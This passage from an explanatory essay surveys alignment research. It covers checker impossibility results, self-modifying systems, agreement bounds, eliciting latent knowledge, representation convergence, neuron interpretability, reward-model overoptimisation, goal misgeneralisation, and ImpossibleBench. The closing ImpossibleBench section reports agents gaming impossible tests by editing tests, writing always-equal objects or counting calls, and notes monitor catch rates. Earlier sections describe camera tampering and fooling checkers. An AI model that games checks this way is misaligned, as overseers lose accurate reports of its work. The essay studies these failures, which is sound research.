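A checker can also avoid the halting problem by rejecting any program it can't show to be safe. Suppose a mail program is written in a language where the delete command is the only way to delete mail, and the checker approves the program only if its text contains no delete command. The checker needs to read the text only once, and every program it approves will keep all the mail. It will reject some harmless programs, such as one with a delete command that never runs. The two-step program in the proof of Rice's theorem contains a delete command, so the checker rejects it without determining whether p stops.

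This checker is sound, because it never approves a bad program, and fast, because its running time stays manageable as programs grow. It is incomplete, because it rejects some good ones. Agarwal argues that no method of certifying alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can be sound, complete and fast, although methods exist that combine any two:

| Method | What it achieves | What it gives up |
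|---|---|---|
| Solvers that search every case | sound and complete | speed, since the time can grow exponentially |
| Calculations with ranges of inputs | sound and fast | completeness, since many checks are inconclusive |
| Approving every system | complete and fast | soundness |

Agarwal tested the second method on a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. The checker calculated the range of values each layer could produce from a range of inputs, and it certified regions covering up to 49% of the square. For the whole square, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. The checker may have been right not to certify some of the square, because the trained network was correct at only 95% of the test points. Checking many small regions separately would also give tighter ranges, but take more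 computing.

Two proofs support the impossibility claim. The first relies on a result by Katz and colleagues that, for a common kind of network that passes its input through a fixed series of layers, finding an input that makes the network break a simple rule is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed input quickly by running the network, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If they are right, no checker can be sound, complete and fast for every network of this kind.

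The second proof resembles Arvan's argument from underdetermination. A fast checker can try only a limited number of inputs, and a misaligned system might behave well on all of them. But the proof works only if the checker sees nothing but outputs, and Agarwal's definition gives it the system itself. In Agarwal's running example, a system contains a single number θ. For inputs between 0 and 1, it returns 1 if the input is above θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. No fixed set of test inputs can always separate an aligned system from a misaligned one, since θ may be just above or just below 0.05. A checker that can read the program can simply compare θ with 0.05, and this test is sound, complete and fast. The impossibility claim therefore depends on the first proof alone, and it applies to the hardest networks rather than every network.

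Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes a similar claim about complexity. As Großmann summarises it, checking a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete in some settings when the policy is expressive enough. One bad input is a short proof that a system is unsafe, but there may be no comparably short proof that no bad input exists. This worst-case result is consistent with what Katz and colleagues found. Großmann also cites an even harder case, a simplified type of transformer for which checking simple properties may need exponentially growing memory.

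Yao's other claims need much stronger assumptions. One is that safety rules contain more "incompressible, arbitrary information" than any feasible network could store. That could be true of rules with no pattern, such as a list of a trillion unrelated exceptions, but the rules people care about are mostly related to one another. Another is that training to improve capability tends to worsen safety, and vice versa. A proof can only assume this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

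### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can, at least in principle, check a fixed finite system, but proves that under certain conditions on how a system rewrites itself, no algorithm can decide whether a safe program will still be safe after its next change. The proof treats "stays safe after the change" as another property of programs and applies Rice's theorem to it.

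Gumbau Mezquita infers that lasting safety certificates are possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This again treats a result about the general case as if it held in every particular case. If an agent rewrote itself every night but couldn't touch the part of the mail system that turns "delete" into "archive", nobody would need to check the new version to know that the mail was safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such shields and accepts that the theorem doesn't apply to a system whose changes are sufficiently restricted, but objects that the system gives up some of its capacity for self-improvement. That is true, but the loss may be small.

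The paper also argues that an AI supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be equally general, so people would need a third system to check the supervisor, and so on without end. But checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one, so a small, fixed proof checker can confirm a proof about a program far more capable than itself. A developer could let a system change itself only when it supplies a proof that the new version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita includes this method, known as proof-carrying code, and points out that it blocks changes that are safe but too hard to prove safe.

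According to another theorem in the paper, a system can fool every practical checker forever. The proof uses a system that behaves properly on the inputs the checker examines and badly on the rest. As in Agarwal's second proof, the checker has access only to samples of behaviour, not to the code. Gumbau Mezquita asserts that any checker that finishes can examine only a limited part of a system's behaviour, but the three-line proof covers infinitely many numbers and takes a few seconds to read.

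The remaining difficulty is practical. Checking takes time, so a system must either wait while people check its latest version or act without a certificate. This is again Wiener's worry about speed, and competition could make developers reluctant to let their systems wait. Gumbau Mezquita says that none of this shows that self-modifying systems are unsafe. Whether a particular system goes wrong is an empirical question.

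### How many messages agreement takes

Even if nobody can certify a system from outside, a person and a machine might reach an understanding by talking. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) analyzes how much they would have to say, for any number of people, machines and tasks. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), explains the simplest case with a human called Alice and a robot called Rob.

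Alice and Rob have one task, which can be in any of D states. If ten yes-or-no facts about a message matter, for example, D is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A function f gives each state a number from 0 to 1, which might measure how good it would be to keep the message. Alice and Rob each know something about the true state. Alice may know she is waiting for a test result, and Rob may know the sender wrote to a thousand other people. Each also has a prior, a set of starting probabilities for the states.

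They take turns to send their current estimate of f. Whoever receives an estimate rules out all the states in which the other would have sent a different number, and then works out a new estimate. They have reached approximate agreement when

P(their estimates differ by at most ε) > 1 − δ.

If ε and δ are both 0.1, their estimates must be within 0.1 of each other with a probability above 90%. Nayebi's bound for two agents and one task is

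number of messages ≤ a constant × (D + 1/(ε²δ²)).

The published version keeps the same general formula, in which this is the special case. If Alice and Rob start with the same prior, an earlier result by Scott Aaronson gives a bound of order 1/(δε²), with no D in it at all. Leaving out the constants, with ε and δ at 0.1, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Yes-or-no facts that matter | Number of states (D) | Messages with the same prior | Messages with different priors |
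|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | about 11,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1,000 | about 1.1 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1,000 | about 1.1 trillion |

At one message a second, the last figure works out to about 35,000 years. On this analysis the gap can close, so the limit is contingent, but closing it may take far more time than anyone has.

### Why the starting beliefs matter so much

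With a shared prior, neither Alice nor Rob can predict whether the next message will push an estimate up or down. The estimates therefore move like a random walk that stays between 0 and 1. While the two still disagree, each message has a probability of at least δ of moving an estimate by roughly ε, which adds about δε² to the variance of the walk. The variance of a number between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so the disagreement can last for at most about 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of states.

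This reasoning fails if the priors differ, because Alice and Rob can then draw different conclusions from the same facts. Nayebi's method first exchanges messages until their beliefs could have come from a common prior. Each informative message splits the states that one of them can't yet tell apart into smaller groups. D states can split at most D − 1 times, which is where the D in the bound comes from. (The extra 1/δ in the other term has a duller cause, since Nayebi uses a version of Aaronson's result for groups of any size.)

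The proof assumes that a disagreement will eventually produce an informative message. That is true with a shared prior but can fail without one. Suppose only one fact matters, neither of them has any evidence about it, and Alice thinks it 90% likely while Rob thinks it 10% likely. Each already knows what the other will say whether or not the fact is true, so neither learns anything from hearing "0.9" or "0.1", and they could repeat these numbers forever. The bound therefore also requires that the two of them have enough information between them to settle their differences.

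If the target is what Alice, the inbox's owner, wants, Rob can adopt her estimate, and they agree after one message. He would have to ask her again about each new decision and would share her mistakes about the facts. But agreement in Nayebi's sense doesn't protect against mistakes either, since both parties may settle on the same wrong estimate.

### Whether the cost is unavoidable

The bound of D + 1/(ε²δ²) is the cost of one method, and a better method might be cheaper. To show that a cost is unavoidable takes a lower bound, which applies to every method. For M tasks and N agents, Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

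M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

This lower bound doesn't depend on D, so it doesn't rule out quick agreement about a task with a trillion states. D appears only in a lower bound for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents establish a common prior in a particular way and no single bit changes anyone's beliefs very much. Nayebi considers this class natural and broad. Even there, D is multiplied by a measure of how far apart the priors initially were, so a machine whose initial beliefs resemble a person's may need much less communication to reach agreement with them.

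Nayebi concludes from the factor M that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of important ones. But the bound rises only in proportion to the number of values. For two agents and an ε of 0.01, again leaving out constants, a million separate values would need about 27 million bits, or about three megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph. Agreement becomes impossible only if people have an astronomical number of values that must be settled one at a time, such as a separate one for each state. Marklund and colleagues' estimate of the information in a safe objective depended on a similar assumption.

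So far Alice and Rob have been able to calculate anything instantly. With limited computing power, they have to estimate each other's beliefs from samples, and the time that Nayebi's method needs grows exponentially with the number of states. In one example, two agents share a prior, have only one task, accept an ε and δ of one half, and have to be fairly hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners. The number of steps they need has about 19 trillion digits. This figure again applies to only one method, and hardly anyone would choose that method.

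Sampling methods of this type have a lower bound too. If two agents disagree only about a case that comes up once in a billion times, they need about a billion samples to notice. The proof shows that random sampling will miss rare disagreements. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when there are many states, but for reward hacking to happen, an agent must also find such a case and have a reason to exploit it. People can look for rare cases deliberately. The owner of the inbox, for example, can mention the hospital before any letter arrives. Nayebi advises concentrating on the cases that matter most for safety, and describes alignment as "tractable in principle".

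The model leaves out motivation by assuming that Alice and Rob both send honest estimates and want to agree. Nayebi shows that assistance games, which also assume a cooperative machine, fit the same framework with a shared prior built in. A machine that reported whatever number would end the conversation could satisfy Alice after one message and then do something else.

The proofs don't require either agent to be a machine. Nayebi remarks that even two people are unlikely to share a prior, so the bounds should also apply to a woman and the colleague who handles her inbox while she is away. Yet a few sentences are usually enough for them to agree, probably because they start with similar beliefs about hospitals, advertising and what people generally mind losing. A language model trained on human writing may start with many of the same beliefs, and experiments can test whether it does.

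## Experiments on whether models and people form the same concepts

In Nayebi's proofs, Alice and Rob may begin with different beliefs, but they share a list of the states the world could be in. A real machine might divide up the world differently from people and predict events very well with concepts that have no human counterpart. In that case, no instruction in human words could pick out what a person meant. If every good predictor had to use such concepts, the gap in understanding would be structural.

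### Facts that the camera does not show

LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a developer who trains a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then searches for actions that lead to footage people like. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so the footage looks fine whatever happens. A good predictor has to take the tampering into account, but people watching the footage won't see it. The problem is how to train the model to report such facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name. One of its proposals is to train a second model, a "reporter", to translate the predictor's internal states into statements people understand.

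The reporter learns from correct answers, which people can supply only where they can check them. In those cases the reporter could do equally well by translating the predictor's states or by working out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two methods give different answers when the footage is misleading, which is when people need the reporter. Translation also requires the predictor to have states that correspond to human concepts. If it has a state that means roughly "someone has covered the lens", people could in principle learn about it. If nothing in its calculations corresponds to lenses or to covering them, even an honest reporter would have trouble telling people what happened.

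John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* raises a similar difficulty about values. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, which are all latent variables, things that a mind infers to explain what it sees and hears. A woman who wants strangers to be happy wants them to be happy, not just to look happy to her, so a machine should not simply maximise her estimate of how things are going. If it showed her pictures of possible worlds and learned from her rankings, it might conclude that she objects to mass killings only when they are reported in the news.

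But some of what people care about may exist only in their picture of the world. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A machine that adopts this person's picture of the world will predict badly, but a better picture may not include ghosts. A commenter on the essay points out that people have often had to give up beliefs about things they valued, and suggests that a machine should learn how people would want it to handle such cases. That seems sensible, though the machine would first have to understand most of their other concepts.

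### Natural latents

Wentworth accepts that an alien with a very different picture of the world could still recognise trees, because examining one tree reveals much about others. On this view, the world determines many concepts, and any good learner will find them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when this must happen.

Take a coin with an unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times, and we treat the first 500 flips (X₁) and the last 500 (X₂) as two separate observations. A latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

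- Mediation: once we know Λ, neither observation gives any further information about the other. Formally, P(X₁, X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation is enough to determine Λ by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The coin's bias meets the first condition exactly, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the later flips from the earlier ones. It meets the second approximately. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, each half of the flips will usually give an estimate between 66% and 74%.

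Suppose Alice thinks in terms of the bias, while Bob uses some other concept. Wentworth and Lorell assume that they make the same predictions about the flips and that Bob's concept also meets the mediation condition. They prove that Alice's latent can be calculated from any such concept if and only if hers is natural. Bob's concept must contain all the information that the two halves share, which includes the bias. If Bob thinks about the coin's shape and weight, for example, anyone who knew exactly how these affect its fall could work out the bias. The converse holds because Bob's concept could be the first 500 flips, or the last 500, so Alice's latent has to be calculable from either half.

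The result still holds when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, and ask which side came up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips. Someone who has seen only a second batch of flips of the same coin has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

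Temperature is another example. It is nearly the same in every small region of a gas at equilibrium, and once we know it, studying the molecules in one region tells us almost nothing more about those in a distant one. A machine that tracked molecules and had no word for temperature could still calculate it.

However, natural latents don't always exist. The heights of fathers and sons are related, but neither height is enough to determine whatever they have in common. The theorem also assumes that both parties already make the same predictions. It ensures only that a translation exists, so they still have to find it.

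For values, the translation may run in the wrong direction. What the owner of the inbox keeps and deletes in January shows much the same habits as what she keeps and deletes in February, so her habits may be close to a natural latent. Any complete account of her wants and weaknesses would include those habits. But a machine has to infer her wants from her habits, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that many different wants fit the same habits.

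### Whether different networks represent things alike

Neural networks turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The numbers from two networks can't be compared directly, but researchers can compare which inputs each network places close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) mainly measures this by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and calculating the share that the two lists have in common.

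Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and found that the models that did well on more tasks were also more alike. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they call "platonic" after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

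The highest score between language and vision was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or weak agreement. A later replication used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours for each, and with those figures unrelated networks would score about 0.01. A score of 0.16 would then mean that between one and two neighbours in ten match, which is far more than chance, though most still differ. Longer and more detailed captions raised the score, so some of the shortfall comes from what captions leave out.

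Their mathematical argument for convergence covers a kind of learner that judges how alike two things are by how often they occur together:

similarity of a and b = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))], up to a constant.

If pictures and text both recorded every event without losing information, this number would be the same for both, and learners of either kind would end up with the same similarities. But real pictures and text lose different information. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph.

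### What survives the corrections of 2026

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Some measures find similarity even between random embeddings if these have many dimensions, so larger networks look more alike. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks offer more chances of a lucky match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pictures and captions so that they no longer belonged together, recorded how high the scores still went, and counted only similarity above that level.

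Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Two measures that compare the whole arrangement of the embeddings became less correlated with the language model's ability, falling from 0.86 to 0.45 and from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close to which, but not on the distances between them, and say that this "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

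*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers linked all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of connections and compared the two sets. More capable models agreed more on which items to connect, but much less on the lengths of the connections. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting conclusions to the studies' different criteria for agreement.

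The lack of agreement about distance could affect how models interpret instructions. Two models may both place the hospital's letter next to a clinic's reminder, and so interpret "treat the reminder like this letter" in the same way. But "keep anything medical" also requires a boundary between what is medical and what isn't, and models that measure distance differently may draw it in different places. One might include a gym's newsletter, while the other might exclude a pharmacy's invoice.

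*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing. Fodor's frog illustrates the difficulty. Even if two frogs had identical brains, we still wouldn't know whether they were tracking flies or small black dots. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

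One practical test of whether two models share structure is to translate between them without matched examples. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that embed text. The method used embeddings from two models, with no record of which ones came from the same text and no access to the models themselves. It learned to convert each model's embeddings into a common form and back, and the translated embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction as the second model's own. This worked for models with different designs, sizes and training data. It also creates a security risk, because someone who stole only a database of embeddings could learn sensitive things about the documents. The task is easier than matching pictures to captions, since both models embed text.

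None of these experiments separates agreement that comes from the world itself from agreement that comes from human choices. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose what to record. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also tend to design systems that resemble human thinking. The source of the agreement hardly matters to the owner of an inbox, as long as her agent learned from human records. It would matter for a system that learned from something else, and Huh and colleagues expect that narrow systems, such as those that predict protein structures, might not converge with the rest.

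### Comparisons with human judgements

Two models could agree with each other and still differ from people. Colour is a convenient test because researchers have mapped how similar colours look to people. In an experiment by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, partly repeated by Huh and colleagues, language models trained only on text arranged colours much as people do, and larger models came closer. Huh and colleagues also obtained roughly the same arrangement by counting how often colours occur together in photographs.

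Zhang and colleagues found in 2018 that vision models judge the similarity of images much as people do, even when the models weren't trained to imitate human perception. These results count against the idea that a good predictor must have alien concepts. But they concern perception, where people have similar eyes and mostly agree. Knowing that orange looks closer to red than to blue doesn't help anyone work out which letters matter to the woman on leave.

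### Readable neurons

Researchers can also look inside a model for units that correspond to human concepts. A neuron in a language model produces one number, its activation, for each token. For years, most researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on the choice of thresholds.

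Other work suggests the same. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described with about as few neurons as specially trained features, which many researchers use instead. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from an Anthropic fellowship programme, found that in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once about 1% of the time or less.

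Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in one model. A judge that read a description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. A slightly wrong description can pass that test fairly easily. For example, "letters that matter to the reader" and "official-sounding letters" would both separate a hospital's letter from a random paragraph about football. More impressively, the researchers also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

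However, a neuron can be readable without matching a human concept. Shone and Dunlap describe one that adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Cammarata followed another that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. People can follow each step, but few have a concept that covers all three. The unexplained halves of neurons could also be important, because any concepts without a human counterpart would probably be among them. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million halves, the unexplained 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 halves.

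Critics have raised further doubts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions for every token. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) studied directions, which are fixed combinations of activations that researchers often treat as concepts. One direction steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly Hewitt applied it.

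Interpretability methods can also find patterns that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which brain scans of a dead salmon seemed to show responses to social emotions in photographs of people.

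A network's design also affects how readable it is. Cammarata recalls that almost no neurons in the last layer of an early vision model made sense to the people who first studied it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture that left the model's size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of them did. This suggests that at least some of the difficulty of reading models is contingent.

### Objects, harm and aims

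Most of this evidence concerns things like colours, places and names. "Harmful" is a harder case, and the natural latents framework helps explain why. If a moderator judges a thousand posts, either half of those decisions will show much the same standard for what counts as harmful, but a second moderator's decisions may show a different one. The concept is stable in each case because of the person's own standard, not because of something in the posts that every good learner would find. "Fair" is similar. If one of two partners did 60% of the work, some people would call an equal split of the profit fair and others would call it unfair, though all of them understand both ways of dividing it.

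A model can still learn such standards as facts about people. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the models had learned something close to "harmful" without those labels, and the labels improved the match. This suggests that the limit is contingent, although a classifier learns the standard of whoever supplied the labels.

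Even if a model and people had exactly the same concepts, the model could understand what people mean and still not aim for it. In the camera example, the predictor represents the tampering correctly, but the system still tampers because it selects actions by how the footage looks. Some deployed models also appear to have understood an aim and departed from it. Shared concepts can't prevent this, but they give people a way to say what they want an agent to do, and perhaps something to look for inside the model when they check it.

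## Experiments on whether scale, data and training narrow the gap

A model that understands an instruction and departs from it might stop doing so with a larger network, more data or better training. Researchers test this by measuring a model's errors at several sizes, or with several amounts of data, and fitting a curve to the results. A common choice is

error = a × n^−b + c,

where n is the size of the model or of its training data. The first part shrinks towards zero as n grows, and b determines how fast. The constant c is the error that would remain however large n became, so a contingent gap has c = 0 and a structural one has c above 0. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the two compare as follows:

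| n | Error if c = 0 | Error if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

Suppose a researcher gives the model 1,000 requests. At n = 100, she should see about 100 mistakes without a floor and 110 with one, but chance alone can easily change the count by ten. At n = 1,000,000, she should see about 1 mistake without a floor and about 11 with one. A small study therefore can't distinguish a structural gap from a contingent one. A large study can do so more easily, but it can't prove that c is exactly zero, because a floor of 0.00001 would look the same.

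Slow progress can also look like a floor. If b were 0.05, a million times more data would only halve the error. And a floor may come from the method rather than the task. Casper and colleagues' raters, for example, stopped making their mistake when they gave numbers instead of comparisons, so an experiment that keeps the method fixed can only show the limits of that method.

### Optimising against a reward model

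Training against a reward model tends to raise true quality at first and then lower it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

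They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

gain with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gain with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how soon over-optimisation undoes the improvement. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gain, 1.25, when d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and the gain falls to zero by d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

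Answer quality peaked higher with larger reward models. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. But enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference to over-optimisation. Quality peaked at about the same distance from the original model, and the reward model overrated the answers by almost the same amount. In this set-up the KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

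The gold model isn't a person, so the experiment measures how far one model falls short of another. If raters never look in the bin, a gold model trained on their ratings will also give a high score to an empty inbox, and that score will not reflect what was lost.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the problem.

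The 2022 experiments also left open how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model

true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in the answers' true quality, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to the prompt. The second limit holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N answers is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and doubling that limit would take about 8 trillion comparisons.

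Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain rose almost exactly in line with √(log M). But for the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for the square root. The two curves imply very different data requirements. With the plain logarithm, about 2 million comparisons would be enough to double the gain from a thousand. The tests on larger reward models did favour the square root.

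The gain never stops rising on either curve, so the limit is contingent, but on the square-root curve a developer would run out of raters long before that mattered. The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, much as Marklund and colleagues assumed for outcomes. The curve fitted real reward models even though they generalise between similar answers.

### Varied data and more data

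*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the video-game agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. The paper uses the term "goal misgeneralisation" for an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. When the researchers moved the coin, their agent still avoided enemies and obstacles.

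More levels of the original kind could not have corrected the agent's goal, so c in the formula was above zero for that kind of data. Moving the coin in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the error, because running right no longer earned the reward in those levels. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, training with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere.

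The gap was harder to narrow in other cases. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for the corner until they scattered the cheese over quite a large area. They trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and a person with no other information might also have chosen the gem.

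A learner may not need new rewards to correct such a mistake. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on the original levels, then kept learning in the changed ones without any information about rewards there. It learned to go for the coin, but it needed to see the changed levels to do so.

### Whether errors become systematic

An agent that always deletes the hospital's letter has a different problem from one that deletes it now and then. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by giving a model the same task many times and using

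error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence". If keeping the letter counts as 1 and deleting it as 0, three agents would score as follows:

| How often the agent deletes the letter | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
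|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| One time in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The best of these agents is also the most incoherent, so a rise in incoherence isn't necessarily bad news.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much more incoherent but about equally accurate.

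Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger ones reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

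Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number and leaves bias unchanged. This works well for exam questions, but Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that actions in the world are often irreversible. An agent that permanently deletes a letter can't undo the deletion, try again and average the results.

They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. However, this conclusion rests on tasks with a clear right answer. They divide bias into parts that correspond to inner and outer alignment, and they believe the outer part, which comes from the objective itself, was negligible in their tasks. They worry that with a badly specified objective, the outer part would dominate as the other errors went to zero. It would then be the c in the formula. Their results mostly show how the rest of the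 error shrinks when c is already small.

### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created a conflict between what people ask for and what a test rewards. They took programming tasks with written descriptions and automatic tests, and altered the tests so that no correct program could pass, which meant that any AI agent that passed had cheated. In one task, a function should have returned 2 for a certain input, but the altered test required 3. They told the agents not to change the tests and, in the main experiments, to stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

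GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in large software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote an object that compared as equal to anything, or a function that tracked how many times it had run and changed its answer accordingly.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects:

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
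|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to stop and report faulty tests | short problems | from 92% to 1% | from over 85% to 33% |
| A way to hand the task to a person | large projects | from 54% to 9% | from 49% to 12% |

The drop to 1% suggests that GPT-5 could recognise the conflict in the short problems. The loosest instructions also asked the agent to pass all the tests, but both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when that request was removed. The gap here looks like one of motivation, which clear instructions can sometimes close. Clear instructions helped much less in large projects, where stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. The wording also had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

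Hiding the tests from the agents nearly eliminated cheating but made them do worse on ordinary tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests preserved their performance but still allowed subtler forms of cheating. AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% in large projects.

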